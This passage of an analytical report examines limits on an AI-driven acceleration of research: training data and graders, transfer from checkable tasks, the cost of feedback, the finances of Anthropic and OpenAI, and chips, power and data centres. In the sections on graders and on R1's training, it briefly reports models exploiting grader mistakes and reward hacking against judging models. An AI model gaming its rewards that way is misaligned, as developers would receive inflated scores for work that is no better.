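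Cunningham and colleagues are more hopeful about the supply of training data, suggesting that post-training data may be easier to expand and to produce automatically than better text for pre-training. They add that developers are only beginning to learn how to build better training environments, and that AI systems could help design future ones.

Checking that the graders themselves are correct is harder. If an AI system writes a grader with a mistake in it, a model that trains on the task may learn to exploit the mistake, and a more capable model will find mistakes that an earlier one missed. A developer could have other AI systems look for ways to exploit each grader before using it, but that would take more compute and could still miss errors that all the systems share.

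A company could measure how far AI-built tasks can replace human-built ones by training one copy of a model on expert-designed tasks and another on AI-designed tasks, using the same compute for each. It would then compare the two copies on new tasks that people had checked. Repeating the test with each new generation of models would show whether better models also build better tasks, as the self-improvement loop requires.

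### How much a model learns from its attempts

Training by trial and error uses a lot of compute for the information it provides. R1-Zero made 512 attempts at each training step, or about 5.3 million in total. Checking an answer shows only whether it is right or wrong, which is at most one bit of information, so the checks provided at most 5.3 million bits, or about 0.7 megabytes. Each attempt could be up to 32,768 tokens long, and twice that towards the end of training. Pre-training, by contrast, can score the model's prediction of every token.

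A small amount of information can still improve a model a lot. R1-Zero's large improvement in mathematics suggests that the pre-trained model could already carry out many useful reasoning steps, and that the rewards mainly trained it to select the right ones. If so, the gains should shrink once a model has learned to use the abilities it already has. Developers may then have to return to pre-training or have the model make many more attempts at harder tasks.

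Cunningham and colleagues note that developers have published few scaling laws for reinforcement learning, so nobody outside the companies can say how quickly the gains shrink. R1-Zero's training record is a poor substitute for a scaling law because the model's score jumped after step 8,200, when the team doubled the maximum answer length. The gain from training is therefore mixed up with the gain from longer reasoning.

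Mechanize estimates that a single task currently takes $2,400 of compute, which pays for 1,200 hours, or 50 days, on one H100 chip at $2 an hour. If the stock of chips is fixed, synthetic data can therefore replace a shortage of text with a greater shortage of compute.

### Transfer beyond checkable tasks

Chan and colleagues think the main uncertainty is how widely the method works outside mathematics and programming. If training a model on mathematics also made it better at law, management or writing, developers would not need reliable checks in those fields.

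Guo and colleagues published scores for R1 at several stages of its development, which give a rough measure of transfer. One stage of reinforcement learning focused on reasoning tasks. A later stage combined reasoning tasks with training that used rewards from a separate model, itself trained to pick the more helpful of two answers. The table shows how many points each stage added.

| Test | Change after training on reasoning | Change after the final, mixed stage |
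|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | +15.0 | +1.7 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | +6.0 | +1.3 |
| Exam questions in many subjects (MMLU-Pro) | +9.7 | +0.9 |
| Following precise instructions (IFEval) | +0.3 | +5.2 |
| Open-ended requests (AlpacaEval 2.0) | +5.7 | +25.5 |
| Open-ended requests (Arena-Hard) | −3.8 | +16.7 |

Training on reasoning helped with exam questions in many subjects but had little consistent effect on answers to open-ended requests. Those answers improved greatly only when the developers rewarded helpful ones directly.

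The comparison has weaknesses. R1 had become worse at mathematics in the stage before its reasoning training, so part of the 15-point gain was a recovery. The judging model learned from examples in the style of Arena-Hard, which may have inflated the final gain on that test. The comparison also covers only one model, from 2025. Still, one founder interviewed by Barber and Denain likewise said that mathematics tasks transfer less well to other abilities, and another interviewee thought that demand for them might be shrinking.

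Developers have responded by widening the range of tasks. Barber and Denain found rapid growth in environments for office work, such as filing expense reports, updating customer records and making slides. When work has no single correct answer, a language model can grade each attempt against a list of criteria, but the model being trained may learn to raise its score without doing better work. Guo and colleagues used rewards from their judging models in only the last 400 steps of R1's training because longer use could lead to reward hacking. R1-Zero, which used only automatic checks, had trained for 10,400 steps.

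### When checks are slow or expensive

AI research is well suited to learning from results, because an AI system can change a program, run it and measure whether it works better. Chan and colleagues expect progress in biology to depend more on feedback from the physical world, which can be slow, noisy or expensive. A drug may look promising on a computer and then fail months later in an animal or a patient.

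The cost of each check determines whether a developer can afford to train a model by trial and error. The table shows what 5.3 million checks, the number R1-Zero received, would cost in different kinds of research. The laboratory price and the size of the larger AI experiment are illustrative, and the figures exclude the cost of generating the attempts.

| Check | Cost of one | Cost of 5.3 million |
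|---|---|---|
| Comparing a number with a known answer | almost nothing | almost nothing |
| NanoGPT speedrun (8 chips for 1.43 minutes) | $0.38 | $2 million |
| Laboratory test at $100 | $100 | $530 million |
| AI experiment on 1,000 chips for a day | $48,000 | $256 billion |

AI research is therefore only partly self-checking. Testing whether a change speeds up a small training run takes little compute, but developers could not afford the number of large runs needed for a model to learn by trial and error which methods work in them. They would have to train models with far fewer attempts at such questions, or train them on small experiments and hope that what the models learn also applies to large ones.

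Slow checks have already limited training on software tasks. Guo and colleagues did little large-scale reinforcement learning on software engineering because the tests took too long, and R1 was not much better at this work than the DeepSeek model it was trained from. They expected to reduce the problem by running tests in parallel with training. Coding environments have since become a major business. Developers can often speed up a slow check on a computer through better engineering, but they have less control over how quickly cells grow or patients recover.

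### Narrow and broad acceleration

These differences in feedback could lead to the narrow acceleration that Cunningham and colleagues describe. In their model, only narrow ability, which is useful for improving algorithms, feeds back into AI research. Broad ability is useful for producing things of value in the wider economy. Algorithmic progress therefore accelerates without outside help if

u + v · w > 1

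Here u measures how existing algorithmic efficiency affects the rate of further improvement, v measures how narrow ability affects that rate, and w measures how efficiency affects narrow ability. Each is the percentage change in the affected quantity when the other rises by 1 per cent. The formula does not include broad ability, so the loop can speed up even if AI gets no better at biology or management.

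For broad ability to accelerate as well, the condition is

u + v · w + q > 1

where q shows how the benefit of better algorithms for broad ability changes as algorithms improve. It is negative if each further gain in efficiency helps broad ability less than the last. This could happen if broad ability runs short of suitable data while narrow ability does not.

Suppose u + v · w is 1.2 and q is −0.3. Algorithmic progress then accelerates, but the second sum is only 0.9, so progress in broad ability slows.

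| Rise in algorithmic efficiency | Pace of algorithmic progress, against start | Pace of progress in broad ability, against start |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0× | 1.0× |
| 10-fold | 1.6× | 0.8× |
| 100-fold | 2.5× | 0.6× |
| 1,000-fold | 4.0× | 0.5× |

Nobody has measured q for the abilities that matter most. Cunningham and colleagues' best guess is that q is close to zero for ability in general, because scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen steadily with the logarithm of training compute. But an index made from benchmarks may be a poor guide to abilities that are hard to test automatically, which are the ones most likely to fall behind.

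Cunningham and colleagues consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one. They acknowledge that this division is a strong simplification. A narrow acceleration would probably also cover much of mathematics and programming, and it would have economic effects. Some long-standing mathematical problems might be solved while less self-contained fields progressed slowly.

A narrow acceleration might also stall. If training on checkable tasks does not teach AI systems to judge which problems and ideas are worth pursuing, they may keep improving on research benchmarks without making the major advances needed for further progress.

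AI systems may instead find an algorithm that removes the division between the two kinds of ability. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a narrow system that tries to raise its benchmark scores and discovers an algorithm that learns from very few examples and keeps updating its weights while in use. Slow and expensive feedback would then be a much smaller obstacle, because a model might learn from a few hundred laboratory tests what now takes millions of attempts. Models could also learn more from the remaining human text.

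## Paying for each new generation of models

Developers spend money on chips for experiments, months of training and well-checked tasks, and this spending has grown with each generation of models. If each generation costs several times as much as the last, a developer can build the next one only if customers or investors supply that much more money. A better algorithm does not directly change how fast businesses adopt AI, what they will pay for it, or the interest rate on a loan for a data centre.

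Faster research leaves companies less time to raise money for each new generation. Suppose one generation costs $1 billion and each later one costs three times as much as the last. The fifth successor then costs $243 billion. If AI researchers cut the time between generations from a year to two months, their company has ten months instead of five years to raise that sum. Sceptics conclude that an intelligence explosion would soon slow to the pace at which companies can raise money.

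### The price of a run and the price of research

In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated that the cost of the most compute-intensive training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a 90 per cent interval of 2.0 to 2.9. If that trend continued, the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. The estimate included staff and energy, and spread the price of the hardware over its useful life. For GPT-4 and Google's Gemini, the largest items were AI chips and staff, each costing tens of millions of dollars. Other server components made up 15 to 22 per cent of the total, the links between machines 9 to 13 per cent, and energy only 2 to 6 per cent.

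If the trend in training costs reaches $1 billion at the start of 2027, it would have been at about $170 million at the start of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the final training run of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, cost more than twice that. But GPT-5 probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, and final runs are only a small part of research spending, so the cost of one run is no longer a good guide to the cost of a generation of models.

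Total research spending is a better guide, and it has kept growing. OpenAI spent $8.6 billion on research and development in the first quarter of 2026, according to *烧钱与营收同步三倍增长，OpenAI Q1财务数据凸显AI盈利困局* (龙, 2026), a Chinese summary of shareholder documents obtained by *The Information*. At that rate a year's research costs about $34 billion, including both staff and compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by Cottier's team that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of developing models. If that still holds, OpenAI was spending about $23 billion a year on research compute, up from $5 billion in 2024, growth of roughly 2.5-fold a year. That is close to the old trend for single runs, although both the share of pay and the 2024 figure are rough.

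Four more years of such growth would bring OpenAI's spending on research compute to about $900 billion a year, which the company does not plan for. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* that OpenAI raised its total compute plan by $256 billion between February and July 2026, to $856 billion. Its published cash flow projections run to 2030, and even the larger plan has to cover running models for customers as well as research. OpenAI therefore appears to expect growth in its research spending to slow.

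### What Anthropic and OpenAI earn and spend

Anthropic's figures are the most reliable because it filed a prospectus with the US securities regulator in October 2026, before selling shares to the public. US rules require the annual accounts in a prospectus to be audited, but not the figures for the latest months. OpenAI has not published a prospectus. Its figures come mostly from documents shown to investors and reported by journalists, who often rely on unnamed sources.

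Anthropic's revenue grew from $386 million in 2024 to $4.6 billion in 2025 and $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*. Headlines about the filing gave a net loss of $80.7 billion for that half-year (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). About $72.4 billion of this was a non-cash accounting charge, recorded because investors' notes and similar contracts that convert into shares became more valuable as the company did. The operating loss, which excludes such revaluations, was $693 million.

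Anthropic's revenue for the nine months to September was $33.2 billion, according to an updated filing reported by Moran (2026) in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, which puts third-quarter revenue at about $16.9 billion. HeadTopics' *Anthropic raises $81.31 billion in record IPO, largest stock-market debut ever* reports that annualised revenue (roughly, the latest month's sales multiplied by twelve) had reached $81 billion by the end of October, up $10 billion in a month.

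OpenAI had more revenue than Anthropic in 2025 but has since fallen behind. Its revenue rose from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $13.1 billion in 2025, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026). PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) cites reports of $10 billion in revenue and an operating loss of $10.9 billion for the third quarter of 2026. The *Financial Times* put the loss at $13.5 billion, according to Dina's *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says 'enterprise run rate doubled'* (2026).

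OpenAI's annualised revenue has been harder to establish. In *OpenAI Faces $20 Billion Annualized Revenue Gap*, Blake (2026) relays a *Financial Times* report that it was approaching $50 billion at the end of September, about $20 billion less than earlier press reports. Blake attributes the gap to different methods of counting. The lower figure fits the quarterly results better, since $10 billion a quarter amounts to $40 billion a year.

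| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, 2025 | $4.6 billion (prospectus, annual accounts) | $13.1 billion (press report) |
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $16.9 billion (from updated prospectus) | $10 billion (investor presentation, through the press) |
| Operating loss, third quarter of 2026 | $0.6 billion (company disclosure) | $10.9 or $13.5 billion (press reports) |
| Annualised revenue | $81 billion, end of October (prospectus) | nearly $50 billion, end of September (investor documents, through the press) |
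| Cash and short-term investments | $131.7 billion, end of June (prospectus) | over $73 billion, end of March (shareholder documents, through the press) |
| Commitments to buy compute | about $800 billion (a reader's total from the prospectus) | $665 billion, end of 2025 (shareholder documents, through the press) |

The estimate of Anthropic's commitments comes from *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), an AI writer's close reading of the prospectus. The commitments equal about ten years of revenue at October's rate, so the company can meet them comfortably only if it keeps growing. OpenAI's commitments equal about 13 years of revenue.

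OpenAI depends on investors much more than Anthropic does. In the first quarter, OpenAI took in $5.7 billion in revenue and spent $3.5 billion serving its customers, mostly on running models. The remaining $2.2 billion covered about a quarter of its $8.6 billion in research costs. Anthropic's sales nearly cover everything it spends.

OpenAI's forecasts of its cash burn, the excess of cash spent over cash received, have also changed a lot in a short time. In June the company expected to burn $25 billion in 2026 and $57 billion in 2027. By December it expected to burn $45 billion and $40 billion, according to CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026), which relays *The Information*'s unnamed sources. The lower figure for 2027 depends on a forecast that revenue will triple to $105 billion. A single disappointing year could lead a developer in this position to cut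 its research.

### The companies that build the data centres

Laboratories rent much of their compute from cloud companies, which pay for the buildings and chips years before they earn the money back. Such spending on long-lived assets is called capital expenditure. In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) tracks the plans that the four largest spenders announce to shareholders.

| Company | Plan for 2026, as of January | Plan for 2026, as of October |
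|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Microsoft | over $140 billion (Fitzgerald's estimate) | $170 billion |
| Total | over $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

By the end of September, the four had already spent more than $515 billion. They spent $210 billion in the third quarter, 84 per cent more than a year earlier. Some of this money pays for things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses. Adding the laboratories' commitments to the cloud companies' spending would count some chips twice, because much of what a laboratory promises to pay is rent on data centres that a cloud company builds.

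Revenue from advertising, shopping and office software used to pay for AI development. Love and Soper (2026), in *Big tech's $750 billion AI bet faces strain with slowing core growth*, report that Google's advertising sales grew in the third quarter at their slowest pace in five quarters, while Amazon's shopping and advertising businesses also slowed. Cloud sales were strong, with Microsoft's Azure up 48 per cent and Google's cloud business more than doubling. Investors were still unhappy, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost nearly $500 billion of market value in a single day.

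The companies now borrow enough for interest rates to matter. According to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026), Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, and Goldman Sachs expects debt to grow by another $400 billion in 2027. Each extra percentage point of interest on that $400 billion would cost $4 billion a year. Bank of America estimates that capital expenditure by the large cloud companies could reach $1,163 billion in 2027, about $163 billion more than the cash their businesses generate. Meta hopes to raise up to $95 billion by selling shares, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026).

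Investors' confidence can change within weeks. In October, Reuters reported that investors had lowered their valuation of Anthropic from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion in one week. The company went public in November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, raising $81.3 billion in the largest stock-market debut on record, and its value returned to about $2 trillion on the first day of trading. OpenAI had hoped to raise at least $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, but by December it was seeking $20 billion at $1.25 trillion, according to Denar.mk's *„OpenAI“ очекува годинава да потроши 45 милијарди долари*.

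Some of the money also returns to the companies that invested it. Anthropic raised a further $26 billion from companies including Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Google and Microsoft, several of which sell it chips or cloud services. These suppliers have a reason to support a large customer, but if AI sales disappointed, they would probably have less to invest just when the customer needed it most.

### Running out of GDP

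Even very patient investors cannot forever finance spending that grows faster than the economy. The economist Basil Halperin argues this in a forthcoming paper, *Running out of GDP*. Cunningham and colleagues, including Halperin, summarise the argument as the possibility that productivity will grow too slowly to support continued increases in AI investment.

The four large companies plan to spend about $725 billion on capital expenditure in 2026, which Tom's Hardware reported as an increase of 77 per cent on 2025. A simple projection assumes that this spending keeps growing at 77 per cent a year, and that US output is $32 trillion in 2026 and grows 5 per cent a year before adjusting for inflation.

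| Year | Capital expenditure of the four companies | Share of US output |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $725 billion | 2.3% |
| 2027 | $1,280 billion | 3.8% |
| 2028 | $2,270 billion | 6.4% |
| 2029 | $4,020 billion | 10.9% |
| 2030 | $7,120 billion | 18.3% |

If the four companies' spending kept growing by 77 per cent a year, it would pass a tenth of US output in about three years and exceed all of it by 2034. Growth that fast must therefore end within a few years, unless AI makes the economy grow much faster.

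Spending growth will probably slow sooner. Bank of America's upper figure for 2027 is about 59 per cent above the plans for 2026, and it may cover more than these four companies. At 59 per cent a year, spending would pass a tenth of US output in 2030, and at 30 per cent in 2033. World output is a better ceiling than US output, because these companies build and sell all over the world. It is roughly four times as large, which adds between two and three years at the original rate. These changes delay the limit but don't remove it, and nobody knows what share of output an economy would devote to AI.

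Once spending reached the limit, compute would keep growing, but more slowly. If spending only kept pace with the economy, at 5 per cent a year, and chips continued to improve 1.35-fold a year, the compute developers could buy would grow about 1.4-fold a year. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips now grows about 3.3-fold a year. Algorithms that need ever larger training runs would then bring smaller gains, and developers would take much longer to make models a hundred times larger.

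An explosion that takes a decade and depends on buying many more chips would run into the limit, but a software-driven one that takes 17 months, as in Chan and colleagues' calculation, would be over before 2029.

### How ability could pay for more compute

More capable models may also enlarge the economy or the company that pays for more compute and data. Cunningham and colleagues describe this feedback loop with equations that apply both to a whole economy, where income is national output, and to a single company, where it is revenue. They think the company version is plainly under way already.

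Davidson, Halperin and colleagues worked out in 2026 when a network of such loops accelerates by itself. Cunningham and colleagues apply their method to AI and obtain the condition

v·w/(1 − u) + y·(t + d) + y·w·(e + i)/(1 − u) > 1

Each letter is the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1 per cent.

- As in the analysis of narrow ability, u is the effect of existing algorithmic efficiency on the rate of further improvement, v is the effect of ability on that rate, and w is the effect of efficiency on ability.
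- The effect of ability on income is y.
- The effects of training compute and of data on ability are t and d.
- The effects of experimental compute and of inference compute on the rate of algorithmic improvement are e and i.

The first term is the software loop. In the second, income buys training compute and data, which raise ability directly, without new algorithms. In the third, income pays for experiments and for running AI researchers. These improve the algorithms, which raises ability and therefore income.

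Money can sustain a loop that would otherwise fade, as a made-up example shows. If u = 0, v = 0.6 and w = 1, the software loop contributes 0.6, which is too little to sustain itself. If t = 1, d = 0.2, and e and i together equal 0.4, the condition becomes 0.6 + 1.6y > 1.

| Rise in income from 1% more ability (y) | Software loop | Training compute and data | Experiments and inference | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
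| 0 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 0.10% | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.76 |
| 0.25% | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| 0.40% | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.16 | 1.24 |

With these values, progress accelerates by itself if a 1 per cent gain in ability brings in over 0.25 per cent more money. The third loop has little effect alone but helps the other two pass the threshold. If y·(t + d) were above 1, the economy could accelerate by buying more compute and data, without better algorithms.

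The condition assumes that purchases of compute and data rise in proportion to income. That assumption would fail if shareholders demanded dividends or if chips became scarcer. A single company can buy more chips without much affecting their price, but the whole industry would drive the price up. The condition also doesn't determine how fast the loop runs. Each cycle depends on sales, construction and delivery, so the loop could satisfy the condition and still take many years to change anything.

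Nobody has measured y well, and the evidence from AI companies differs from the evidence for the wider economy. Cunningham and colleagues report that AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, with Anthropic a notable exception. They also cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives by Ivan Yotzov and colleagues. Nine out of ten executives said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent and output by 0.8 per cent over the next three years. If they are right, AI will not enlarge the economy fast enough to postpone Halperin's limit by much.

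A company can grow without the economy growing, by taking a larger share of what customers already spend. That growth can help fund new models only while there is spending left to take. Revenue understates what AI is worth, since many people would demand far more than the subscription price to give up their chatbots. Charging closer to that value would give a developer a larger budget, but competition makes this difficult.

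Cunningham and colleagues note that laboratories finance much of their spending from outside investment rather than sales, which complicates the measurement further. In their model, y could then stand for all the extra money that better AI models bring in, including investment. Impressive models can attract investment long before they increase sales, so the loop may run faster than customers adopt AI. The loop can also stop while the models are still improving, if investors lose confidence.

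### Whether revenue can keep up

People who expect continued acceleration can point out that customers have paid more, and sooner, than past growth suggested. At the industry's usual threefold growth, Anthropic's revenue would have been about $14 billion in 2026, and the company passed that within six months. OpenAI's revenue grew 3.5-fold in 2025 and would grow 2.7-fold this year if it matched an earlier forecast of about $35 billion. Both rates exceed the 2.4-fold annual growth that Cottier and colleagues found in the cost of training.

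OpenAI's plans support a similar conclusion. The July presentation that enlarged the compute plan also lowered the projected cash burn to $278 billion, which Blake gives as the total for 2026 to 2030. The company must therefore have expected much more revenue or large savings elsewhere. This is weaker evidence than Anthropic's results, because OpenAI was presenting these projections to people it wanted money from, and its burn for 2026 has since turned out far higher than it expected in June.

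Better algorithms also help the budget indirectly, because a company keeps more of each dollar it earns when its models become cheaper to run. OpenAI's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of serving customers, rose from 33 per cent in the first quarter of 2025 to 39 per cent in the first quarter of 2026. Anthropic's operating loss fell from 184 per cent of revenue in the first half of 2025 to about 4 per cent in the first half of 2026, because its compute costs grew far more slowly than its sales.

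But competition can force companies to pass such savings on to customers. If efficiency doubles and competition halves the price, revenue rises only if customers more than double their use. Both companies have begun to cut the prices of some models, and OpenAI priced GPT-6.1 Terra at half as much as two of its other models. Customers benefit, and wider use may eventually bring in more money, but a breakthrough that every laboratory copies within months may add little to the budget of the laboratory that made it.

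Recent revenue growth may not last. Anthropic's revenue rose 45 per cent between the second and third quarters, which Mowshowitz considers disappointing by the company's standards and attributes partly to stronger rivals. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that growth could decline. It expects computing and infrastructure to remain its largest operating cost for the foreseeable future, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic's IPO Reality Check*.

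### An explosion on the existing budget

A software-driven explosion might not need a larger budget. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* compares efficiency gains to population growth among automated researchers. A company whose research workforce grows this way does not have to wait for new customers, new loans or faster economic growth.

Sceptics answer that the company still has to pay for the chips it has. Experiments and automated researchers run on chips that the company must rent or power every month. This cost is already growing. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months.

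The published accounts allow a rough test of how serious this is. In the most expensive case, a company stops serving customers, loses all its revenue and moves every chip to research. Its total costs stay at their third-quarter 2026 level for the 17 months of Chan and colleagues' calculation.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Costs in the third quarter of 2026 | $17.5 billion | $20.9 billion |
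| Costs over 17 months | $99 billion | $118 billion |
| Known reserves | $131.7 billion in June, plus $107 billion raised in November | over $73 billion in March, before later spending and fundraising |

Anthropic could pay for the whole period more than twice over. It could also pay for 27 months, which is how long the period lasts in the same calculation if each new model needs a three-month training run. That would cost about $157 billion. OpenAI's reserves in March would not cover 17 months, which would cost $133 billion if the *Financial Times* figure for its loss is right. These totals somewhat overstate the cash needed, because both companies pay their staff partly in shares and no company would have to give up all its customers.

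They also leave out growing spending commitments. A company that has promised hundreds of billions of dollars for future compute can't hold its costs steady for long, though it would get more chips for the money. The test also assumes that shareholders would accept losing the sales that made the company valuable. Anthropic has prepared its investors for some of this. According to Mowshowitz, its prospectus presents "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement, as the core of the business plan and warns that the company will lose to its rivals without it.

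Money is therefore a much weaker obstacle to a short, software-driven explosion than to one that requires several more rounds of larger data centres. At least one developer already has enough money to attempt a software-driven explosion on the chips it rents. But if the software loop needed more compute after a year or two, the developer would have to ask investors for far larger sums, with little or no revenue to show them unless its new models had quickly begun to earn money.

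## Building chips, power supply and data centres

A developer with the money for more computing power still has to wait for factories to make the chips, builders to put up a data centre, and a power company to supply it with electricity. AI researchers who worked a hundred times as fast as people would shorten the design work but not the weeks a wafer spends in a factory. If an intelligence explosion needs more hardware, manufacturing and construction therefore limit its speed.

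### From wafer to working data centre

A chip for training AI starts as a silicon wafer, on which a foundry, usually Taiwan's TSMC, builds circuits layer by layer. Other factories make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that supply data quickly enough to keep the processor busy. A packaging plant then joins the two. In TSMC's method, CoWoS, the processor and memory sit side by side on a thin layer of silicon because, as Epoch AI explains, conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections between them. Manufacturers build the packaged chips into servers, which technicians install in a data centre.

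The table's time for building a data centre comes from Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, which tracks construction through satellite images and permits. The other times are rough industry figures.

| Step | Usual time |
|---|---|
| Making the processor in an existing plant | 3 to 4 months |
| Making the memory, in parallel | 4 to 6 months |
| Packaging, assembly and installation | 2 to 4 months |
| Building one of the largest data centres on empty land | under 2 years |
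| Connecting it to the grid | 1 to 5 years, sometimes longer |
| Building a new chip plant | 3 to 5 years |

Many of these steps overlap, so the total time depends mainly on the slowest one. If the factories have spare capacity and a data centre with power is ready, new chips can be running within a year of the order. If the factories are full, more chips require a new factory. TSMC began work on its first plant in Arizona in 2021 and reached volume production there at the end of 2024.

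Chan and colleagues calculate an acceleration that takes about 17 months. A data centre begun on the first day might open just as the acceleration ended, and a chip plant begun the same day would open years later.

### How fast the hardware grows

The stock of AI chips has nevertheless grown very fast, because companies placed large orders years ago and have kept enlarging them.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time |
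|---|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier language models, since 2020 | 5× (4× to 6×) | 5 months |
| World stock of AI computing power, since 2022 | 3.3× | 7 months |
| Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5× | 9 months |
| Computing power of the largest data centre, since August 2024 | 3.3× | 7 months |
| Electrical power of the largest data centre, since mid-2024 | 2.3× | 10 months |

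All five estimates come from Epoch AI. For the world's stock, people usually quote the doubling every 7 months in its chip sales data, but that figure includes 2023, when ChatGPT's success set off a surge in orders. Quarterly additions grew about sixfold that year, according to Epoch AI, and have grown about 2.5-fold a year since. If that continues, the stock will eventually grow at the same rate. The newer estimate, which Juniewicz and You published on 29 October 2026 in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, is therefore the better guide to the next few years. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may reflect a pause before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin.

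Training compute has grown about twice as fast as the total computing power of the world's AI chips. If both rates continued, the share of those chips needed for the largest training run would double every year. Developers have some room to increase that share, because most AI compute probably goes to other uses. But Epoch AI concludes that the whole build-out would have to accelerate for scaling to continue. Capital expenditure on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year.

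The largest data centres have enough computing power for much larger training runs than those publicly known. Epoch AI puts the largest run it knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. It estimates that a data centre Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, has the computing power of 700,000 H100 chips. At 40 per cent of their maximum speed, that many chips could repeat the Grok 4 run in three weeks. Developers may since have trained larger models without disclosing it.

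### How much progress came from compute

A slowdown in hardware matters more if compute produced most of the past progress. If compute and algorithmic efficiency multiply, as is usually assumed, each one's share of the progress is its share of their combined growth on a logarithmic scale. Ho estimates that compute grew ten-million-fold and efficiency 22,000-fold from 2012 to 2023, which would mean compute accounted for 62 per cent of the progress.

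Compute's share for recent years depends on the estimate of efficiency growth. With training compute growing fivefold a year, the share is 64 per cent if efficiency grows 2.5-fold, 56 per cent if it grows 3.5-fold, and 41 per cent if it grows tenfold. A reasonable summary is that compute accounts directly for about half.

Hardware growth may have contributed more through better algorithms than it did directly. Researchers used the same growing stock of chips to find and test those algorithms, some of which help only in large runs. A halt in hardware growth would roughly halve the pace of progress if algorithms would have improved as fast without more chips, but it would nearly stop progress if their improvement depended on more chips.

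### Memory and packaging

Supplies of processors, packaging and memory have been tight since 2023, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*. Packaging was the main shortage in late 2024 and early 2025.

AI companies could obtain more processors by outbidding the makers of phones and personal computers for capacity in existing plants. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used only about 12 per cent of the world's most advanced processor output, so in principle they could have obtained about eight times as much. But they used more than 90 per cent of the world's CoWoS packaging and high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips also need. Almost no other buyers were left to outbid for those, so further growth requires new production lines or lines converted from ordinary memory.

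Memory rose from 52 to 63 per cent of spending on AI chip components between the start of 2024 and the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, while packaging fell from 19 to 15 per cent and processors stayed near 14 per cent. This is only indirect evidence that memory is scarce, because the increase could reflect more memory in each chip as well as higher memory prices.

These shortages have slowed growth but not stopped it. Broadcom, which makes Google's AI chips, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, 65 per cent more than in the second, and their combined computing power doubled. One company's increase in one quarter may come partly at the expense of others waiting for the same components, but it shows that a supplier that has the components can expand within months.

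### Power, grid connections and local opposition

The New Carlisle site has a power capacity of about 1.1 gigawatts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. AI computing as a whole uses tens of gigawatts, which Epoch AI compares to the consumption of New York state.

Chips are becoming more efficient, which slows the growth in power demand. The record for computing power at one site has grown 3.3-fold a year and the record for electrical power 2.3-fold, so each watt supports about 1.4 times as much computing each year. If the world's AI computing grew 2.5-fold a year and efficiency kept improving at that rate, AI's power use would grow about 1.75-fold a year. Starting from 30 gigawatts, it would reach 280 gigawatts in four years, more than half of the United States' average electricity use.

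Power plants and transmission lines take longer to build than data centres. Before connecting a very large customer, a utility has to study whether the grid can carry the load, and the grid may need new lines, substations or generators. Some developers avoid part of the wait by generating their own power. xAI did so with gas turbines at Colossus 1, its first large site in Memphis, though there are waiting lists for turbines too.

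Speculative requests make the queues longer. A developer may ask several utilities to supply the same project and build only where the first one agrees, so the others study a project they will never supply. Texas, which attracts many of these requests, tightened its review in 2025 with Senate Bill 6. Anyone seeking a connection of 75 megawatts or more must disclose duplicate requests, show that they control the site, and pay at least $100,000 for an initial study. These requirements add work for each project, but they may speed up the serious ones by removing speculative requests from the queues.

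Local opposition can stop a project. Cunningham and colleagues cite a June 2026 report in *The Economist* that at least 20 American data centre projects were cancelled after local pushback in the first three months of the year. Projects cancelled over the previous three years were worth $85 billion. That is small compared with the roughly $725 billion of capital expenditure that four companies plan for 2026 alone, and a company that loses one site can often build at another. The number of cancellations matters more as a sign of where politics is heading. Faster AI research would not shorten disputes over planning permits, and might well cause more of them.

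For now these physical limits look more pressing than money, at least for Anthropic. Epoch AI judged in an August 2026 case study of the company that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in frontier compute.

### What slower growth would do to forecasts

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) contains the most explicit forecast of a hardware slowdown. It measures ability by METR's time horizon. An AI system's time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for software tasks that the system completes with a given reliability. The horizon at 50 per cent reliability doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025.

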